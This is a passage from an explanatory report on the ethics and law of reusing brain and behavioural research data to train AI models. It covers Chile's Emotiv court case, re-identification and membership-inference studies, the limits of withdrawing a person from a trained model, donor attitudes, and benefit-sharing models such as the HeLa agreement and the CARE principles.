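Buckwalter and other implant recipients are working with Mathews on a standard addition to these forms that would tell participants about the privacy risks. The group also wants participants to have access to their data. Caltech said it was evaluating his concerns.

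### The senator who took Emotiv to court

In Chile, a customer rather than a research participant brought the main court case about reusing brain data. The customer, Guido Girardi, had championed a constitutional amendment to protect brain activity when he was a senator. He bought Emotiv's Insight headset, which arrived in March 2022. It recorded his brain's electrical activity and saved everything to the company's cloud. Because he had chosen the free licence, he could not export his recordings. He complained that Emotiv kept brain data for "scientific and historical research" even after users closed their accounts.

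Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data and to stop it selling the headset in Chile until it changed its privacy policy. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and could have withdrawn his consent, but had never asked to. It called the risks he described hypothetical. It also argued that Chile's privacy law did not cover the research data, because the company had fully anonymized them and stored them apart from users' personal details, which made them statistical data. BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023) adds that users could opt out of sharing data for research.

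A lower court rejected Girardi's case in May 2023, but the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that decision in August. The judges relied on a Chilean law that requires prior, express and informed consent for scientific research on people. They held that the question of whether Girardi had agreed to research at all came before Emotiv's argument about anonymity. Accepting the terms for a consumer product did not count as consent to research, which had to be specific and state the research's purpose.

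This reasoning reverses the order of the US rules because consent comes first, even if the company removes or replaces participants' names. This approach would be much more useful to participants who object to the purpose their data serve rather than to a loss of privacy.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything stored in its cloud or portals from Girardi's use of the headset, and ordered the health and customs authorities to assess the product. It did not ban sales, although Emotiv told Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that it had halted them in Chile. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the health authority concluded in 2024 that the ordinary rules for medical devices did not cover the headset.

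The order also did not mention AI models, so Emotiv could leave unchanged any it had already trained on Girardi's recordings. Chilean judgments bind only the parties to a case, so other users would have to bring their own cases.

### International texts that do not bind

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency in the use of neural data, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees. A UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, so each country decides whether to turn it into law.

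The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, addresses reuse more directly in its *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025). Under the draft, the results of any analysis could be used only for the purposes people originally agreed to. Later uses, especially drawing new conclusions about a person, would require renewed consent unless the data were anonymous enough to prevent re-identification. That exception could be narrow in practice, because the draft also warns that even anonymized neural data may be re-identifiable.

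Taken alone, this passage would require developers to ask many participants again before training a model on their recordings. But elsewhere the Council of Europe accepts that a law can permit research without consent if researchers apply safeguards such as ethics review and a clearly defined purpose. The draft, dated September 2025, had unfinished passages and did not settle which rule should prevail when a developer describes AI training as research.

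Even a final version of the guidelines would only advise governments and companies on how to interpret Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty. The treaty binds the countries that have joined it, but a participant could not sue a company for breaking the guidelines. The guidelines could still influence the authorities that enforce national privacy laws, and an ethics committee could adopt the rule on renewed consent even if it is not binding.

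## Can a participant be identified in a trained model, or withdrawn from it?

Researchers can delete a participant's recording, but once other people have downloaded a model trained on it, nobody can reliably remove the participant from the model. Software can match brain data to the right person in groups of up to a few hundred people. Identifying who was in a large health model's training data is much harder, and a 2026 audit of three brain foundation models did not recover anyone's recording.

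### Recognising someone in a dataset

It is possible to tell that two scans come from the same brain without knowing whose brain it is. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates singling a person out from finding out who they are. Naming the person requires another source that links the name to a face, a brain or personal details.

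The easiest way to identify a participant from a structural MRI scan of the head is by their face, because the scan captures its shape and photographs are easy to find. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) describes two experiments by another team. In 2019, face-recognition software used photographs to pick the correct scan for 70 of 84 people. In 2021, an updated version did so for 97% of 157 people. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues tested free software on 182 people in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025). According to Pernet and colleagues, the software was correct in at most 59% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% for commercial systems.

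This is why open archives ask researchers to remove the face before sharing a scan. In the 2021 experiment, removing the face cut the success rate to 3–10%, depending on the tool. The rate rose to 28–38% when the team filled in the missing face with an average one.

Jwa and colleagues argued that even these figures overstate the danger, because a real attacker would rarely have a list of only 157 candidates. They simulated people, each described by 1,000 random numbers, and added noise until a simple matching program was right about 10% of the time among 157. When they enlarged the group, accuracy fell to 0.8% among 6,500 people, roughly the number of Black women aged 25 to 29 in the Pittsburgh area, and to 0.03% among the area's 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49. For scans with a filled-in face, accuracy was still 8.6% among 6,500.

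A longer list of candidates does make any match harder. But the simulation used random numbers instead of real faces, and it started from the accuracy of 2021 software. An employer who suspects that one of five employees joined a study also has only five candidates to check. Jwa has an interest in the question as well. The Transmitter reported that she was drafting OpenNeuro's response to NIH's proposed restrictions.

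People can be identified from their brain activity, without an image of their face. In fMRI, researchers measure how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. *Spine-prints* cites a pioneering study in which this pattern identified individuals among 126 people with up to 95% accuracy. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, needed as few as 40 of 64,620 such pairs. Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults is similar*, studied 140 people aged 12 to 30 and also matched scans taken 12 to 18 months apart about as well as scans from the same day. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan*, the method worked in 483 adults aged 18 to 89.

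EEG can be almost as revealing, though some studies exaggerate this by taking both recordings from one session. *Extraction of brainprint by means of autoencoder with attention mechanism* cites drops in accuracy of 10% and 20% when researchers used separate sessions. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) used separate sessions in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, and their best method still picked the right person out of 54 in 90.8% of cases, compared with 1.85% for guessing.

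The researchers then altered the recordings to even out statistical differences between people. This cut the matching success rate to 9.9%, while software that decodes imagined movements from the recordings lost only 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. However, all five matching methods relied on how the EEG channels vary together, so a different kind of method might do better.

*Bridging Privacy and Utility* (Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for anonymising recordings of 35 sleepers. The method reduced recognition of the sleepers from 86% to 3% or less, about the level of guessing. But a new recognition model trained on the altered recordings identified them 62% to 65% of the time, so the first, easier test understated how identifiable they still were.

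Pernet and colleagues rated 34 types of brain data and classed only one, raw structural MRI and CT scans, as identifiable. They classed 20 others, including EEG and fMRI connectivity, as "distinctive". They argue that these can single a person out but are hard to connect to a name, mainly because few public databases link brains to names. That seems right for a stranger who has only public data, but a company that sells EEG headsets may store customers' recordings with their account details. The raters were neuroimaging researchers, who benefit from data sharing. They also left out people with visible abnormalities of the skull or brain, who are easier to recognise.

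### Could someone's choices identify them?

Participants in Psych-101 made an average of about 178 choices each. A sequence that long may well be unique, but that alone does little to identify the person who made it, because people don't repeat the same sequence in their next experiment and so there is usually nothing to compare it with.

The information recorded alongside participants' choices is more of a risk. Pernet and colleagues imagine a neighbour who knows that a woman took part in a study and finds her in the data by her age and occupation. They also cite an analysis of neuroimaging datasets in which questionnaire scores were unlikely to identify anyone, but demographic details were riskier because many combinations occurred only once. Psych-201 can include a participant's age, nationality and diagnosis, which together could reveal far more than their choices. If researchers forgot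 to remove a participant's recruitment platform ID, anyone could also link all the studies that person had joined.

Response times, which many experiments record, might also identify participants. Pernet and colleagues point out that companies already use typing rhythms and clicks to single people out for advertising. It is not yet known whether response times are stable enough to match someone across different tasks, and the answer may depend on the tasks.

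### Can a model reveal who was in its training data?

A model often fits the examples it trained on slightly better than new ones. Someone who already has a person's recording can run it through the model and look for an unusually good fit, an attack called membership inference. The attacker may learn that the person was in a study of, say, Parkinson's disease. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) explains that the risk grows with overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns.

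Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested models trained on heart recordings. With access to the models' internal summaries, they separated participants from non-participants perfectly for two small datasets and two of the four types of model. On the largest dataset, they could detect at most about 28% of participants at a false alarm rate of 1%. Even these results may be too high, because the non-participants came from other datasets and the attack may partly have detected differences in hospital equipment rather than in people's hearts.

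In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant difference between patients whose medical records were in the training data and patients whose records were not.

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on brain data. Tai audited three EEG foundation models with a membership test, which ranked a training example above a new one between 50% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But Tai tested a small classifier added on top of each model, so the result does not show whether someone could detect a participant's EEG among the recordings used for pretraining.

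Tai had more success at recognising people from the models' internal summaries of their EEG. Given earlier summaries from 20 people, he matched a new one to the right person 95% of the time for one model, 76% for another and 47% for the third. These people did not have to be in the training data. A company that shares only the summaries, and not the recordings, is therefore still sharing data that can single people out. The samples were small, and in a test on 13 sleepers the match was right only 20% of the time.

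### Can a model reproduce someone's data?

Language models and image generators have reproduced some of their training examples after repeated prompting, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Pernet and colleagues warn that models that generate artificial MRI scans can do the same. Developers usually call this memorisation, and it is hard to measure in medicine because a correct guess may come from general knowledge. For example, a model may predict insulin for a patient with diabetes without having memorised that patient's data.

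Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the hospital records of 228,508 patients to test whether it memorised individuals. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Medical knowledge could not help the model predict the label, so it could do better than chance only by memorising individual patients. It scored 0.549 for patients in the training data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000.

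They also gave a second model, trained without the labels, the opening of a patient's record, just long enough to be unique, and checked whether it then generated a diagnosis of depression. For patients with depression in the training data, it did so 16.4% of the time at its best stage of training, compared with 16.8% for similar patients it had not been trained on. This test found no sign that the model had learned which patients had depression, although it had learned how common depression was.

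Tonekaboni and colleagues got less reassuring results when they gave a model more information. A patient's age revealed nothing sensitive, but the first 50 entries of a record made sensitive diagnoses easier to predict. In one case they entered only that a 48-year-old had a history of falls and had been discharged shortly after a transfer to the emergency department, and alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the model's continuations. This could be memorisation or a crude generalisation about people who fall. The researchers suggest changing details such as age to see whether the prediction disappears, which would help tell the two apart. They also warn that people with rare diagnoses are at greater risk.

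Tai found no copies of raw EEG in his audit, but he did not try to reconstruct recordings from the models. ZUNA would suit a test like Stibbe and colleagues' because it generates EEG to fill in missing channels. Large brain foundation models probably memorise little about most people, but until someone runs such a test, this is a guess based on health records.

The guess is much weaker for small training sets. A speech model tuned on three people's scans learns from far fewer people than even the overtrained model, which was trained on 1,000 patients. Its added layer is also designed to predict how particular participants' brains will respond to speech, so part of the system is a model of those people.

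Memorisation adds little risk when anyone can download the recordings. It matters more if the archive restricts access, or if a participant withdraws and the model becomes one of the few places where traces of the recording remain.

### What can withdrawal mean after training?

| Response to a withdrawal | What it achieves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future use | Keeps the recording out of later models | Existing models and everyone's copies of the data |
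| Delete the archive's copy | Prevents new downloads from that archive | Other copies and existing models |
| Retrain without the person | Removes their influence from the new model | Older versions and anything built on them |
| Approximate unlearning | Reduces their influence at lower cost | Possibly some influence, as well as older versions |

Of these, only retraining fully removes a person's influence from a model, but retraining the whole model for every withdrawal could be very expensive. A developer can plan for this by splitting participants into 20 equal groups, training a separate model on each and combining the models' outputs. When one person withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used their data, which takes about a twentieth of the work.

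The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. If withdrawals fall at random, each one has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any particular part. The average number of parts that $k$ withdrawals touch is therefore:

$$20\left(1-\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^k\right)$$

Ten withdrawals affect about 8 of the 20 parts on average. Fifty affect about 18.5, so the developer has to redo 92% of the training. The 158 people who confirmed their withdrawal from UK Biobank after the leak would almost certainly affect all 20. Handling 50 requests separately as they arrive would take even more computation, because retraining one part 50 times is equivalent to two and a half complete training runs.

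Splitting the data also makes each model worse. Chen and colleagues found that an EEG model gained about one percentage point each time its pretraining data doubled. A twentieth of the data is more than four doublings short of the full dataset, so a model trained on it might score about four points lower. Combining the 20 models could recover some of the loss.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights to cancel out what it learned from one person, for example with a few extra training steps that make it fit that person's data less well. It is hard to prove that this worked. If an audit can't detect someone in the model before unlearning, failing to detect them afterwards is no evidence that anything was removed. Most participants in a large dataset would be undetectable from the start, because each of them changes the model so little.

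### Why nobody can recall a released model

If Zyphra retrained ZUNA without one participant's data, it could ask people to switch to the new version, but anyone who had already downloaded the old one could legally keep using it.

Replacing ZUNA's weights would not update the models that others have already built on it. Fine-tuning consists of changes to the old weights, so a developer who had fine-tuned them would have to repeat the process from the new version, as would anyone who had built on that developer's model. Most of them would have no legal duty to do this and no way of knowing that a participant had withdrawn.

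### When have regulators ordered companies to delete models?

The US Federal Trade Commission has made several companies delete models or algorithms along with the data behind them. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it required Everalbum, whose photo app had kept pictures after users deactivated their accounts, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

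None of these cases involved data from an ordinary research archive. Cambridge Analytica comes closest, because an academic created the personality quiz that collected the data. But the Commission objected that the quiz had falsely told people it would not collect their names, not that their data had been used beyond the research they consented to. A developer that downloads open EEG files has made no promises to the participants, so a regulator would find it harder to accuse the developer of deceiving them. In Chile, the order against Emotiv covered a customer's recordings but did not mention models.

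An order to delete a model works best while the company has the only copy. If Everalbum had published its model's weights, the Commission could have made it delete its own copy but not every copy that other people had downloaded.

### Which promises can researchers keep?

An open archive can promise to delete its copy of a recording and stop offering it for download, but someone has to know which recording belongs to the participant who is withdrawing. Under Open Brain Consent's template, researchers eventually destroy participants' names and contact details, which protects privacy but may make withdrawal impossible. In principle, a participant could make a new recording and ask the archive to find its match, using the same methods that worry privacy experts. Few people would go to that trouble.

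A controlled archive can promise more because it knows who has the data. It can tell every recipient to delete a recording by a certain date and leave it out of future training. It must then check that they did, since about 700 institutions failed to confirm to UK Biobank that they had deleted old files. An archive can also state in its agreement what must happen to models, as NIH does when it requires researchers to give up certain models at the end of a project.

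A developer that keeps its weights private can promise to leave the data of participants who withdraw out of the next version, and could limit the cost by retraining only once a year. If it plans to release the weights, the consent form should say that participants can't withdraw from the model after the release date. They could still stop the archive and the developer from using their recordings in new ways. Similarly, the donors in *Catalona* could stop giving samples but could not get the old ones back.

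No researcher or company can promise to remove someone from every model trained on their data once the weights are public. A consent form that says "You can withdraw at any time" is therefore misleading unless it also explains what will happen to trained models. This matters most to the few volunteers who spend dozens of hours in a scanner, because each of them may supply a third of a model's brain data. Researchers can offer these volunteers a real right to withdraw by keeping the weights private, since retraining a small speech model on the other two participants' scans takes fairly little compute.

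## What can participants object to if no one is harmed, and what are they owed?

Many participants would care what their data were used for even if nobody could ever link a recording, or a list of choices, to the person it came from. In a large US survey, 70% of people who were willing to donate to a biobank in general became unwilling when they heard about at least one particular use. A duty to help medical research may outweigh some of these objections, but it does little to justify training a commercial general-purpose model. If a company profits from such a model, an equal share for each participant would usually be a few dollars, which is one reason many writers prefer to return the value collectively.

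### Interests that have nothing to do with harm

A person has a non-welfare interest in how others use her contribution if she cares about the use for moral, religious or cultural reasons, even though it will never affect her. A pacifist may not want her blood to help develop a weapon, however well the laboratory protects her identity. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) argues that US research rules ignore such interests because the rules are mainly meant to prevent harm. It gives the example of the Havasupai, who arguably would not have been harmed by the schizophrenia research if they had never found out about it.

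In June 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,599 adults from a panel that represents the US population. They described an imaginary biobank that would use donated tissue and medical information in any study it allowed, after a committee had checked that the study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. They called this blanket consent, although the committee's review makes it closer to broad consent. They asked whether people would donate on these terms, and then whether they would donate "even if" researchers might use their sample in each of seven ways.

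| What researchers might do | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| No particular use named | 68.0% |
| Make stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Grow human organs in pigs for transplants | 64.2% |
| Study the origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Look for genes that make people more violent | 58.1% |
| Make vaccines against biological weapons, and perhaps such weapons too | 56.5% |
| Develop patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
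| Develop safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Every question except the one about stem cells reduced willingness. Commercial profit put off about 13% of people, even though the question included a reminder that most new drugs come from companies.

These figures probably overstate how many people would act on their objections. The researchers chose uses they expected to be controversial, and first told respondents that some research might conflict with their beliefs. Refusing a hypothetical biobank also takes no effort. When real participants learned that insurers had used UK Biobank's data, only 31 withdrew. Still, the survey shows that people who consent to research in general can object to particular uses, which is a problem for anyone who treats an old consent form as approval of AI training.

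Most respondents did not reject delegation. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (2016) that 44% found blanket consent unacceptable and 43% found being asked before every study unacceptable. Fewer objected to compromises, such as letting donors exclude certain types of research or giving them easy access to information about current projects so that they could withdraw. Between 28% and 35% found each compromise unacceptable, and no more than 7% called any of them the worst option.

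*Secondary research use of personal medical data* reports on 7,430 Dutch patients who were asked about uses beyond academic research, such as companies developing medicines or apps. Some 29% fully approved and 8% entirely disapproved, while 42% said it depended on who would benefit or what the purpose was. A consent form that mentions only "commercial use" doesn't give this last group the information they need to decide.

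### Is there a duty to help anyway?

The strongest reply to these objections is that people ought to help when doing so is almost no burden to them. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. They argue that groups have a similar duty. If many people can together produce a large benefit with only a small burden on each, each of them ought to contribute. For example, if people could together end a blood shortage by each posting a few millilitres of blood, everyone should.

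They argue that this duty can justify using health records without consent when the risk is minimal. Asking for consent can also damage the research. In a review they cite, only about half of patients agreed, and those who refused tended to differ from the rest in characteristics such as age, income and health. When Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped.

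Only 49% of Black respondents in De Vries and colleagues' survey were willing to donate before they heard about any particular use, compared with 71% of white respondents. If the same difference appeared in a brain study, an AI model trained on the volunteers' data might work less well for Black patients. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (Müller, 2022) describes a proposal that people from under-represented groups therefore have a special duty to share their records. That would place the heaviest duty on some of the people with the most reason to distrust researchers, and it seems fairer to expect researchers to earn their trust.

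Müller rejects a general duty to share records for medical AI. One of his arguments, taken from the philosopher Thomas Ploug, is that sharing a record does not itself rescue anyone. A doctor may later save a patient with a tool trained on it, but by then the person who shared the record is no longer involved. The argument is not very convincing, since people also give blood long before the accident that makes someone need it.

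His better argument is that even if citizens must help to make rescues possible, they could do so by paying taxes or giving blood instead of sharing their records. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, likewise denies that easy rescue creates a "perfect" duty to take part, meaning one that leaves people no choice about when or how to help. Someone who objects to a particular use of her EEG could then refuse it and still do her share in another way.

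Müller also disputes how Porsdam Mann and colleagues measure risk. They estimated that about 0.02% of Americans became victims of a health-data breach between 2009 and 2016, whereas about 0.7% were injured in traffic in 2009 alone. Müller replies that such averages leave out how serious the harm is and which groups are most exposed to it. Perfect anonymity would settle that dispute in favour of sharing, but for someone with a deep moral objection, helping a project she thinks is wrong may still be a much greater sacrifice than getting her clothes muddy.

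Participants can object to a bad use of a model even if each of them contributed very little to it. A developer might disagree, because removing one person's choices from Centaur, the model trained on 160 psychology experiments, would make no detectable difference. But if a contribution that small can't make someone partly responsible for a bad use, it can't create a duty to support a good one either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues base that duty on everyone's contributions counted together, and participants can base their objections on the same total.

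The duty also depends on the benefit being large. A seizure detector that hospitals can afford might meet that condition. A general-purpose model that could end up in a medical device or an advertising product is much harder to defend this way, because nobody can yet say what the benefit will be.

### Does human-like AI raise new objections?

Participants could object to human-like AI systems for several reasons. Cell lines and genetic databases have already raised some of them, but not all.

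The clearest new objection is to AI that imitates a particular person. The agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews answer questions as particular people would. Such interviews are among the hardest kinds of data to make anonymous, but even if nobody knew whom an agent imitated, a political campaign could use it to test messages that the real person would have refused to help with. Researchers can't learn Henrietta Lacks's opinions from HeLa cells, which carry her genes, or participants' opinions from a genetic database. The stem cell result suggests that many people don't mind researchers copying their cells, but it doesn't show how they would feel about a copy of their judgement. This objection does not apply to Centaur, which contains no separate model of any participant.

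Predicting people in general is less new. Researchers used UK Biobank's genetic data to build predictors of height and cognitive ability, which can be applied to people who never joined. A cell line raises this issue only indirectly, because it helps scientists learn how human cells work, not how people behave. Prediction alone also seems a weak reason to object to a model like Centaur, because psychologists run experiments on decisions partly to predict them, and participants could reasonably have expected that. An objection to how someone uses the predictions is stronger.

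Companies might use models trained on participants' data to persuade or monitor people. A company could try thousands of versions of an advertisement on a model of human choices and show customers only the most effective one. Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv, which trained a brain foundation model partly on hospital patients' EEGs, specializes in neuromarketing, the use of brain data to study how people respond to products and advertising. They do not report that Emotiv used this model for marketing, but a patient could reasonably object to the possibility. Genetic databases raised a similar issue when insurers used UK Biobank's data. HeLa cells did not, because a drug company uses them to make treatments, not to persuade or monitor people. A trained AI model can itself become the monitoring product, whereas an insurer first has to turn a research finding into a policy or a price.

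Replacing paid participants with AI models would harm them financially, even if their data were anonymous. Someone who earns money from online studies may help to train a model that researchers later use instead of paying people like her. Biobanks also allow researchers to recruit fewer people, but patients who give blood do not usually live on the payments, and Henrietta Lacks had no income from her cells to lose. The threat to online workers is limited for now, because models trained on Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, predict people much less reliably in unfamiliar experiments. A worker would not protect her income by withholding her data, because developers could train the model on everyone else's.

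The clearest precedent for harm to groups comes from genetics. The survey question about violence included a warning that genes linked to violence might be more common in some ethnic groups, and that finding this could increase prejudice. Members of those groups could suffer whether or not they had donated. A cell line from one person can also affect relatives, since the HeLa genome may reveal disease risks that Lacks's descendants share.

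Brain data can also harm a group that is left out of it, because other people's brains become the standard. Hanley and colleagues warn that a model trained on a narrow sample may learn one pattern of attention or emotion as "normal", so that a classroom or workplace product misreads people who differ from it as inattentive or impaired. They cite an EEG system for detecting Parkinson's disease that was 81% accurate for men but 64% for women. Some EEG caps also fit certain hairstyles poorly, which makes the recordings worse or excludes people from studies. Including a group can harm it too if the published results stigmatize its members, and a participant can't consent on behalf of everyone the results describe.

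### What could participants get back?

Companies already benefit from data that universities collected for science. Meta's 2023 research on decoding what people see from their brain activity drew partly on THINGS-MEG, an open academic dataset of the magnetic fields that brains produce. Hanley and colleagues argue that people whose brain data help to make a profit must have some claim to a return, though they don't object to such collaborations in themselves. They reason that brain data are arguably an extension of a person's bodily identity. That argument is weaker for a list of choices in a gambling game, though a participant could still say that sharing the profits would be fair.

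Consent forms give people little idea of what to expect. Samuel, Hardcastle and colleagues (2022) read recruitment documents from 19 publicly funded European biobanks for *Exploring how biobanks communicate the possibility of commercial access*. Most mentioned commercial use but did not explain how the public would share in the benefits and risks. One in Heidelberg told participants that, for ethical and legal reasons, it must not pay them. Estonia's biobank gives donors the right to see their own genetic data and to receive free genetic counselling.

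| Form of return | What people get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual payment | A fixed sum | Finding everyone, often to pay them very little |
| Royalties | A share of later revenue | Tracing revenue through models built on other models |
| Shared access | Free or cheap use of the data, model or product | Many participants have no use for a model |
| Community fund | Money for patients, research or a particular community | Deciding who belongs to the community |
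| Seat in decisions | A say in who uses the data and why | Choosing representatives and giving them real power |

These can conflict, as they do with ZUNA, the EEG model that Zyphra released for free. Any hospital or university can use it, which is a generous form of shared access. But because it is free, there may be no revenue to pay royalties from, and participants have no say in who else uses the model. A company that kept its model private could give a discount to the hospitals that supplied the data, which is close to what Hanley and colleagues suggest for poorly resourced places.

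### Why many writers prefer collective return

Suppose a company earned $100 million in revenue from a model trained on Psych-101 and set aside 1% for the people whose choices it used. It would have $1 million to divide among 60,092 participants:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{60{,}092} \approx 16.64$$

Each person would get about $16.64, or a little over nine cents per choice. If finding and paying each person cost the company $5, that would use up 30% of the money. The company would also have to know who the participants were, so stronger anonymity protections would make it harder to pay them.

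The same $1 million could achieve more if it were spent in one place. It would cover five years of running a secure computing environment, by the University of Pittsburgh's lowest estimate. It could also go to a patient organization or pay for new recordings from people missing from existing datasets.

Hanley and colleagues also object to individual payment as a form of commodification, and worry that it would pressure marginalized people to sell data they would rather keep private. They therefore want companies and laboratories to develop collective arrangements before individual payment becomes the norm.

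### The case for paying people anyway

Most of the people in Psych-101 took part in short experiments, so $16.64 might be more than some of them originally earned. Many also took part for money, so a company can hardly argue that paying them again would turn a gift into a commodity. Hanley and colleagues' worry about pressure is also weaker here, because paying people for data they have already given can't tempt them to join the study.

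Individual payment also lets participants decide how to use the money. A university that puts it into a research fund may spend it on work it wanted to do anyway, while participants who would rather pay a bill get nothing. People who prefer to support research could donate their share.

Having to pay even a small amount for each participant might lead developers to find out whose data they have and leave out data they don't need. An online platform could handle these payments fairly cheaply by adding them to participants' existing accounts, without telling the developer who the participants are.

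Payment makes the most sense when only a few people supply the data. If the same $1 million went to the three volunteers whose scans Moussa and Toneva used to tune a speech model, each would receive about $333,000.

But money does not resolve every objection. Receiving $16.64 from a surveillance product is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to help build one. A share of the profits might even make her feel more complicit. She would need a way to refuse that use of her data, or at least a say in the decision.

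### How the Lacks family got a say

In 2013, researchers in Germany published the first full genome of HeLa cells. Henrietta Lacks's relatives worried about what it could reveal about their own health, and the researchers took the data offline. NIH's director at the time, Francis Collins, then met the family three times over four months. That August, NIH (2013) announced that researchers would have to apply for the full genome data and that two family members would sit on the six-person group reviewing applications.

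Under NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013), researchers may use the data only for health or biomedical research and must apply again after a year. They may not sell the data or try to contact the Lacks family. They must disclose any patent or product they expect to develop, and their publications must acknowledge that the cells were taken from Henrietta Lacks without her knowledge or consent.

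Henrietta Lacks's family now has three of the eight seats on the group that reviews requests to use genome data from her cells, according to *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024). By December 2024, researchers had submitted 98 requests. NIH's director had approved 91 and refused one. Staff had rejected five because the applicants did not answer questions, such as those about their commercial plans, and one was awaiting a decision. So few refusals could mean that the family rarely objected, or that researchers with controversial projects did not apply. The family could not have blocked a project alone, because the group only makes recommendations and the director decides.

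The arrangement also relies on cooperation. NIH admits in the agreement that anyone with HeLa cells could sequence them again. According to Scientific American, NIH had calculated that pieces of HeLa data equivalent to 400 genomes were already public. Archives that wanted to put open EEG recordings behind a similar committee would have the same problem with existing copies.

Some relatives asked about compensation, but Scientific American reports that direct payment was "not on the table". In 2020, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research funder, made a six-figure gift to the Henrietta Lacks Foundation. Center for Genetics and Society's *Wealthy funder pays reparations for use of HeLa cells* (2020) describes the gift as the first attempt by a major biomedical research organization to make financial reparation for the use of the cells. But the relatives themselves had received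 no compensation before their first legal settlement in 2023, according to PBS's *Family of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells were taken for medical advancement, settles*.

NIH knew which family to invite because Lacks's identity was already public. Finding representatives for the people in Psych-101 would be much harder, since they took part in 160 unrelated experiments and may agree about very little. An archive of Parkinson's recordings could more easily invite patients, although one patient's view of commercial AI may not be typical.

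### When a community has authority

The CARE principles for Indigenous data go beyond committee membership. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and an international network of Indigenous data groups developed them. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) links them to concerns about secondary use and limited benefit sharing, while Indigenous communities also see reasons to support open data and machine learning.

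CARE is meant to complement FAIR, a set of principles that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An open brain archive can follow FAIR very well without settling who benefits and who decides. Under CARE, the use of Indigenous data should bring tangible benefits to Indigenous communities, according to *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*. CARE covers data about individuals as well as peoples and their lands, so it could apply to a single volunteer's brain scan.

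The authority comes from Indigenous peoples' rights to govern themselves, which the United Nations has recognized in a declaration. *Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing* explains that this authority continues wherever the data are stored, under the related idea of Indigenous data sovereignty. A tribe could therefore expect a say in how recordings of its members are used, even after a university had uploaded them to an archive in another country. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* treats tribes' own research codes as a way to set such expectations.

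De-identification can make it harder for a tribe to exercise its authority over its members' data. If researchers remove participants' tribal affiliation along with their names, the tribe may never learn that a developer has trained a model on the data. Keeping the affiliation would help, but in a small community it could also make individual members easier to identify.

Extending the same authority to most other participants would be difficult. A tribe often has a government that can negotiate with a university and answer to its members, while people who happened to join the same EEG study have none. A patient organization could speak for some of them, but they may never have chosen it. Members of a tribe can also disagree with each other. If someone wanted to share her brain scan after her tribe had refused, a rule that protected the tribe's authority would override her choice.

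## Which rules should govern which data?

No single rule suits every dataset, because a rule that protects implant recipients could make anonymous choice data unusable. A committee should control access to old hospital recordings and to the models trained on them, while most openly licensed choice data can stay open. Companies that run implant trials and researchers who record people to train AI should ask their participants about AI training, since they still can. Any rule will achieve little unless its conditions also apply to the trained model.

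### The main positions

Many neuroscientists want de-identified data to stay open. Jwa and colleagues argue that open sharing lets the largest number of people make discoveries with the data and makes research more accountable to the public. Even Hanley and colleagues, who want more control, cite the Protein Data Bank, an open archive instrumental in research that won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Tor Wager, a neuroscientist at Dartmouth College, told The Transmitter that broad restrictions on brain scans would bring "minimal benefit and lots of harm". But unlike protein structures, brain and behaviour data come from people who may object to how others use the data, and openness gives them no say.

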